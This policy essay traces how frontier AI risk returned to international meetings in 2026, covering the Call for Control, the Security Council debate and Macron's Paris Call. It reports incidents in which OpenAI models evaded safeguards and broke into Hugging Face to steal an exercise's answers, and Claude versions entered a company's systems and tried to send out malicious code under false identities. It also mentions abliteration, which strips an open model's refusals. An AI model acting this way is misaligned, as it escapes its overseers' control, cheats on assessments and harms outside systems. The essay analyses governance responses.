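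Stuart Russell's attack on governments in New Delhi was about their general failure to regulate AI companies, and nothing in the declaration answers it.

India's defenders can reply that the summit focused on impact, as its host had promised, and that many of the new signatories have far more pressing needs than a definition of frontier AI. But, as in Paris, a second, shorter text among the governments with frontier developers would not have disadvantaged countries such as Ethiopia and Peru.

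Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It has signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, so its signatures are a poor guide to what it will do. But the Swiss government has already accepted the Seoul statement's language on weapons and on models that evade human oversight, and it could return to risk thresholds without contradicting anything it has signed.

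## The return of frontier risk to leaders' meetings in 2026

The declaration that leaders endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 does not mention frontier AI. Frontier risk later came up at the UN Security Council, and AI was on the agenda at a G7 summit. Nine months after New Delhi, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that ended with a text on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. These discussions all took place outside the summit series that governments had founded to discuss frontier risk.

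### From a restricted model to the G7 lunch at Evian

Anthropic helped revive discussion of frontier risk in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Even so, governments now had an example of a frontier model that its developer considered too risky to sell to everyone.

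In June Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government had barred all non-Americans from using the models, so Anthropic suspended them for every customer.

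G7 leaders met at Evian in the French Alps three days after the withdrawal, which had shown America's allies how easily they could lose access to the best models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way there that countries needed to "build out and diversify". Many of the leaders therefore saw dependence on American AI as the pressing danger. Building more European and Canadian models would reduce that dependence but would not make any model safer.

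Macron held a working lunch on AI on the last day, 17 June. Its theme, "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", was closer to the Paris agenda of 2025 than to Bletchley's. The expected guests were the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and six smaller developers, including Mistral. All nine companies except Google DeepMind signed Macron's safety text in November. The lunch may have mattered most for bringing the group together.

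### The incidents of July and the Call for Control

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. Signatories of the 2025 Paris statement had supported plans for the Dialogue and for an independent scientific panel, which now exists with Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair. Both are real results of the UN route, but a dialogue among nearly 200 countries was never likely to respond quickly to an emergency. The first serious incident began three days after the Dialogue opened.

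In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, writes that between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they were working on. He also writes that several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which should not have had internet access either, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to send out malicious code using false identities.

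These incidents are far less serious than the extreme case, in which nobody can regain control of a system, but they are much stronger evidence than the staged experiments of December 2024. In February 2025 Anne Bouverot, the Paris summit's organiser, had said there was no evidence of a loss-of-control risk "today". France's foreign minister now called models that act outside their designers' limits a very real threat, and thought it naive to assume that governments had heard of every incident.

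On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees and executives also called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*.

The first leaders' text to respond to the incidents came from Finland and Norway. Published on 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories made three requests:

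- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

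The last request is the most significant, because no leaders' declaration from the summit series had mentioned risk thresholds. The institution would resemble the World AI Organization that France's own AI commission had proposed. However, the signatories only asked states to "explore" it and did not suggest where any threshold should be set.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the text at its launch, the Finnish president's office announced in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen also signed for the European Commission. The countries included Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as Türkiye, which had signed neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration. The group was broader than critics of narrow safety talks might have expected. It did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, although the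 text remained open to others.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's presidency in September and used it to call a high-level meeting on AI. Barrot gives the summer's incidents as the reason, so they probably explain the meeting better than the Mythos decision does.

The Council had discussed AI before. Envoy Magazine's *Security Council Confronts AI* lists meetings led by Britain in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names Bengio among the speakers expected at the South Korean meeting. In 2026, France took the new step of asking the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear after failures involving their own models. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke.

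OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had praised the "very different energy" of the Paris summit, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both statements. It also reports that Barrot compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, 19 months after banners at the Paris summit had read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

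The speakers' proposals overlapped a good deal. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman also asked for rapid reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested building systems that let states verify frontier models' capabilities. The biological weapons ban looks the most achievable, because it would not require governments to agree about loss of control or to restrain their own companies much.

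The Council's permanent members disagreed about almost everything else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming technological cliques and forcing other countries to take sides, and promoted open-source models. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), published by Xinhua, reported that Russia's representative accepted that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. Only Britain and France argued for common international rules. The meeting was a good place to question company heads, but binding limits were hard to agree on there because any of the five can veto a Council resolution.

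### The Paris Call of 9 November

Macron then devoted a whole defence council to AI on 14 October. French presidents use these meetings to deal with national security. Domestic law was moving more slowly. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, notes that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

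On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. They agreed on a text that the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), gives the full wording. The signatories made commitments on evaluation, responsibility and incidents.

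Governments, researchers and developers promised to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of tools and results. A government without a testing institute could then see how several models had performed on comparable tests. They gave the international network of safety institutes a role in making methods and results comparable.

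The commitment on responsibility contains both the strongest language and some of the weakest. Signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise requires nothing in a country without them. Governments also recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, even when the harm crosses borders.

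Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to support outside evaluation. The promise on evaluation leaves them room to opt out, since it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". Their firmest promise was to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering the stages before release is an important addition, because companies can hardly rely on rules about public release to prevent incidents like those of July. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model running on other people's machines. Developers acknowledged part of this problem by mentioning "abliteration", a way of altering an open model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they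 did not say what they would do about it.

Signatories committed to sharing information about incidents and to early warning. They saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in reporting serious ones to each other, including AI control incidents. They left open how to organise this, agreeing only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments also promised confidential channels that whistleblowers could use without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

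*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's objection that the Call lacked enforcement power, and also stresses the absence of shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the signatories set no deadlines and gave nobody the job of checking whether companies kept their promises. The Call also drops the companies' Seoul promise to stop work on a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, and instead has them pledge to be able to switch a model off.

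### Who signed, and which earlier meetings they named

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the six smaller developers invited to Evian: Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy, Sakana AI of Japan and Synthesia of Britain. Four civil society bodies also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

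The Dutch copy, posted the next morning, lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It lists only nine companies, because Sakana AI is missing for no obvious reason. According to the Canadian page, the text was open to new endorsements, so the Dutch list of countries is probably more up to date. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) confirms that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took part, but does not mention a signature.

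Macron announced that he had obtained commitments "from all" those present. This was an exaggeration, since Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but his government did not sign.

In the opening paragraphs, the signatories credited several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork: the Hiroshima process (a G7 initiative on advanced AI that began in 2023), the companies' Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They did not mention the 2025 Paris summit. This was not necessarily a snub, since they also left out Bletchley and New Delhi, and Macron had no reason to disown his own event. Still, a French host looking for earlier work on frontier risk went back to Seoul and passed over the summit held in his own capital, which seems to have offered little he could cite.

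### The Paris Call beside the 2025 statement

The two Paris texts are similar in length and have very little else in common.

| Subject | Paris statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Risks to information integrity | Models that evade safeguards and enter real systems | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons; loss of control |
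| Testing | Nothing on frontier models | Mandatory before release, with access for independent evaluators | A common framework; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Developers' duties | Voluntary commitments noted | Transparent safety protocols | Disclosure of known risks; ability to shut models down |
| Governments' duties | Further work on information integrity and transparency | Common standards; shared incident reports | Published test findings; clearer liability; channels for whistleblowers |
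| Risk thresholds | None | A meeting of states when models cross them | None |
| Countries | 58 | 20 at launch | Six at first; nine on the Dutch list |

By the count used for the earlier texts, the Paris Call has about 880 words and uses "risk" 13 times, or 14.8 times per 1,000 words. The rate was 15.9 in the Bletchley Declaration and 1.3 in the 2025 Paris statement. "Frontier" also returns, with six uses. "Safety" appears only four times, the same as in 2025, so counting that word alone would not show the change.

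The Call for Control proposes stronger government requirements than the Paris Call, the other 2026 text. Its signatories wanted mandatory testing and some use of thresholds, and the Paris Call has neither. One likely reason is that companies signed the Paris Call. Only governments had signed the earlier summits' declarations, and a government can ask for mandatory testing without first persuading the companies that would face it. In return, Macron got detailed promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in a text that governments also signed, which makes it easier to hold the companies to account. Mistral signed too, but as of June it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

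### American control at home and a British plan for the G20

The US government intervened in the release of frontier models at home, although Kratsios's speech to the Security Council could suggest that it wanted no controls on frontier AI. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. It then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. No government that signed the Paris Call is known to have intervened so forcefully in the release of a frontier model.

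Trump's remarks on AI risk varied. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

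These positions are more consistent than they appear, because the administration wanted to decide for itself which American models were dangerous and opposed rules that would give other governments a say. JD Vance had argued much the same in Paris. American officials may therefore test a model thoroughly before release without sharing what they learn with the rest of the world. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government would not publish details of how its testing system worked.

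Britain wanted the international agreement that the United States was resisting. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that company heads were admitting they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and added that "they are right". *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same week Burnham announced, in his first UN speech, an AI defence partnership with the United States and a G20 push for global rules that Trump rejects.

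If the Dutch list is correct, Britain also signed the Paris Call without the United States, which it had not done in February 2025. This weakens the idea that British governments will sign only what Washington signs. It also partly supports the official explanation for the 2025 refusal, because the Paris Call covers the national security questions that ministers had said were missing then. However, different prime ministers made the two decisions, and the July incidents had changed the argument by the time of the second.

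On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a dangerous turning point, at which AI systems could improve themselves without human control. Xinhua's *Le PM britannique exhorte les nations à maintenir l'IA sous contrôle humain* (2026) reports that he based this partly on recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

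Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The first three are close to the commitments in the Paris Call. The G20 is attractive because it includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed in Paris. But its agreements depend on consensus, so Britain will have to find wording acceptable to an American president who opposes robust regulation and a Chinese government that is suspicious of Western clubs. The New Delhi declaration shows how weak such wording can be.

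Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has also suggested international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Peter Kyle promised mandatory safety testing in February 2025, so Britain is now making a domestic promise depend on an international negotiation it cannot control.

Meanwhile, voluntary texts are multiplying. In early December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which followed a meeting called by King Charles III. A nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the principles, although the headline of LaCasse's article, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, credits Britain. Google's willingness to sign makes its absence from the Paris Call more noticeable. Each new document also makes it harder for outsiders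 to tell which promises a company still considers itself bound by.

### A passing phase or lost time

One reading of these events is that the neglect of frontier risk in Paris was a passing phase. France, under the same president who had hosted the 2025 summit, called the Security Council meeting and persuaded companies to address loss of control in writing. The testing institutes, their network and the Seoul commitments had all survived for leaders to use. New capabilities and real incidents brought leaders back, and a better paragraph in the 2025 statement would not have changed when those occurred and probably would not have prevented them. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, and Barrot stresses that the accidents happened even though both had undertaken to make their models more secure.

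France still has its earlier priorities, and the phrase "passing phase" goes too far if it implies otherwise. On 2 December the Élysée announced a public-private programme for European research on sovereign AI, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The same day it published another "Paris call", for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness. France has added frontier risk to its industrial policy, and it could have done so in February 2025.

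The other reading is that the Paris summit delayed progress. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries wanted proposals on thresholds within nine months. In November 2026, at most nine countries promised to begin work on a common framework, and they still had no thresholds. The delay is perhaps clearer in incident reporting. Two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Bengio was still asking for an agreed definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, so governments apparently had neither at the time of the break-in. Early drafts of the 2025 statement had included monitoring of companies' commitments and a global forum, but both were dropped. Either might have given officials a starting point.

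It is uncertain how much of this delay Paris caused. Thresholds were technically difficult to set, and the Trump administration would probably have rejected a common standard whatever the French had proposed. American policy is also the main reason the 2026 agreements are smaller than Seoul's. Other countries have less of an excuse, since leaders from 20 countries were willing to ask for mandatory testing without the United States in September 2026.

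The new agreements are stronger than the old ones in some respects. They include promises from companies to be able to shut a model down during training and from governments to protect whistleblowers. Ministers in Seoul had not obtained either promise, although they had described models that might escape human oversight. The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul agreements on thresholds and on the promise to stop. The case that the Paris summit delayed safety work is therefore stronger than the case that it weakened safety agreements overall, and it rests mainly on work that governments had already asked for and then had to start again.
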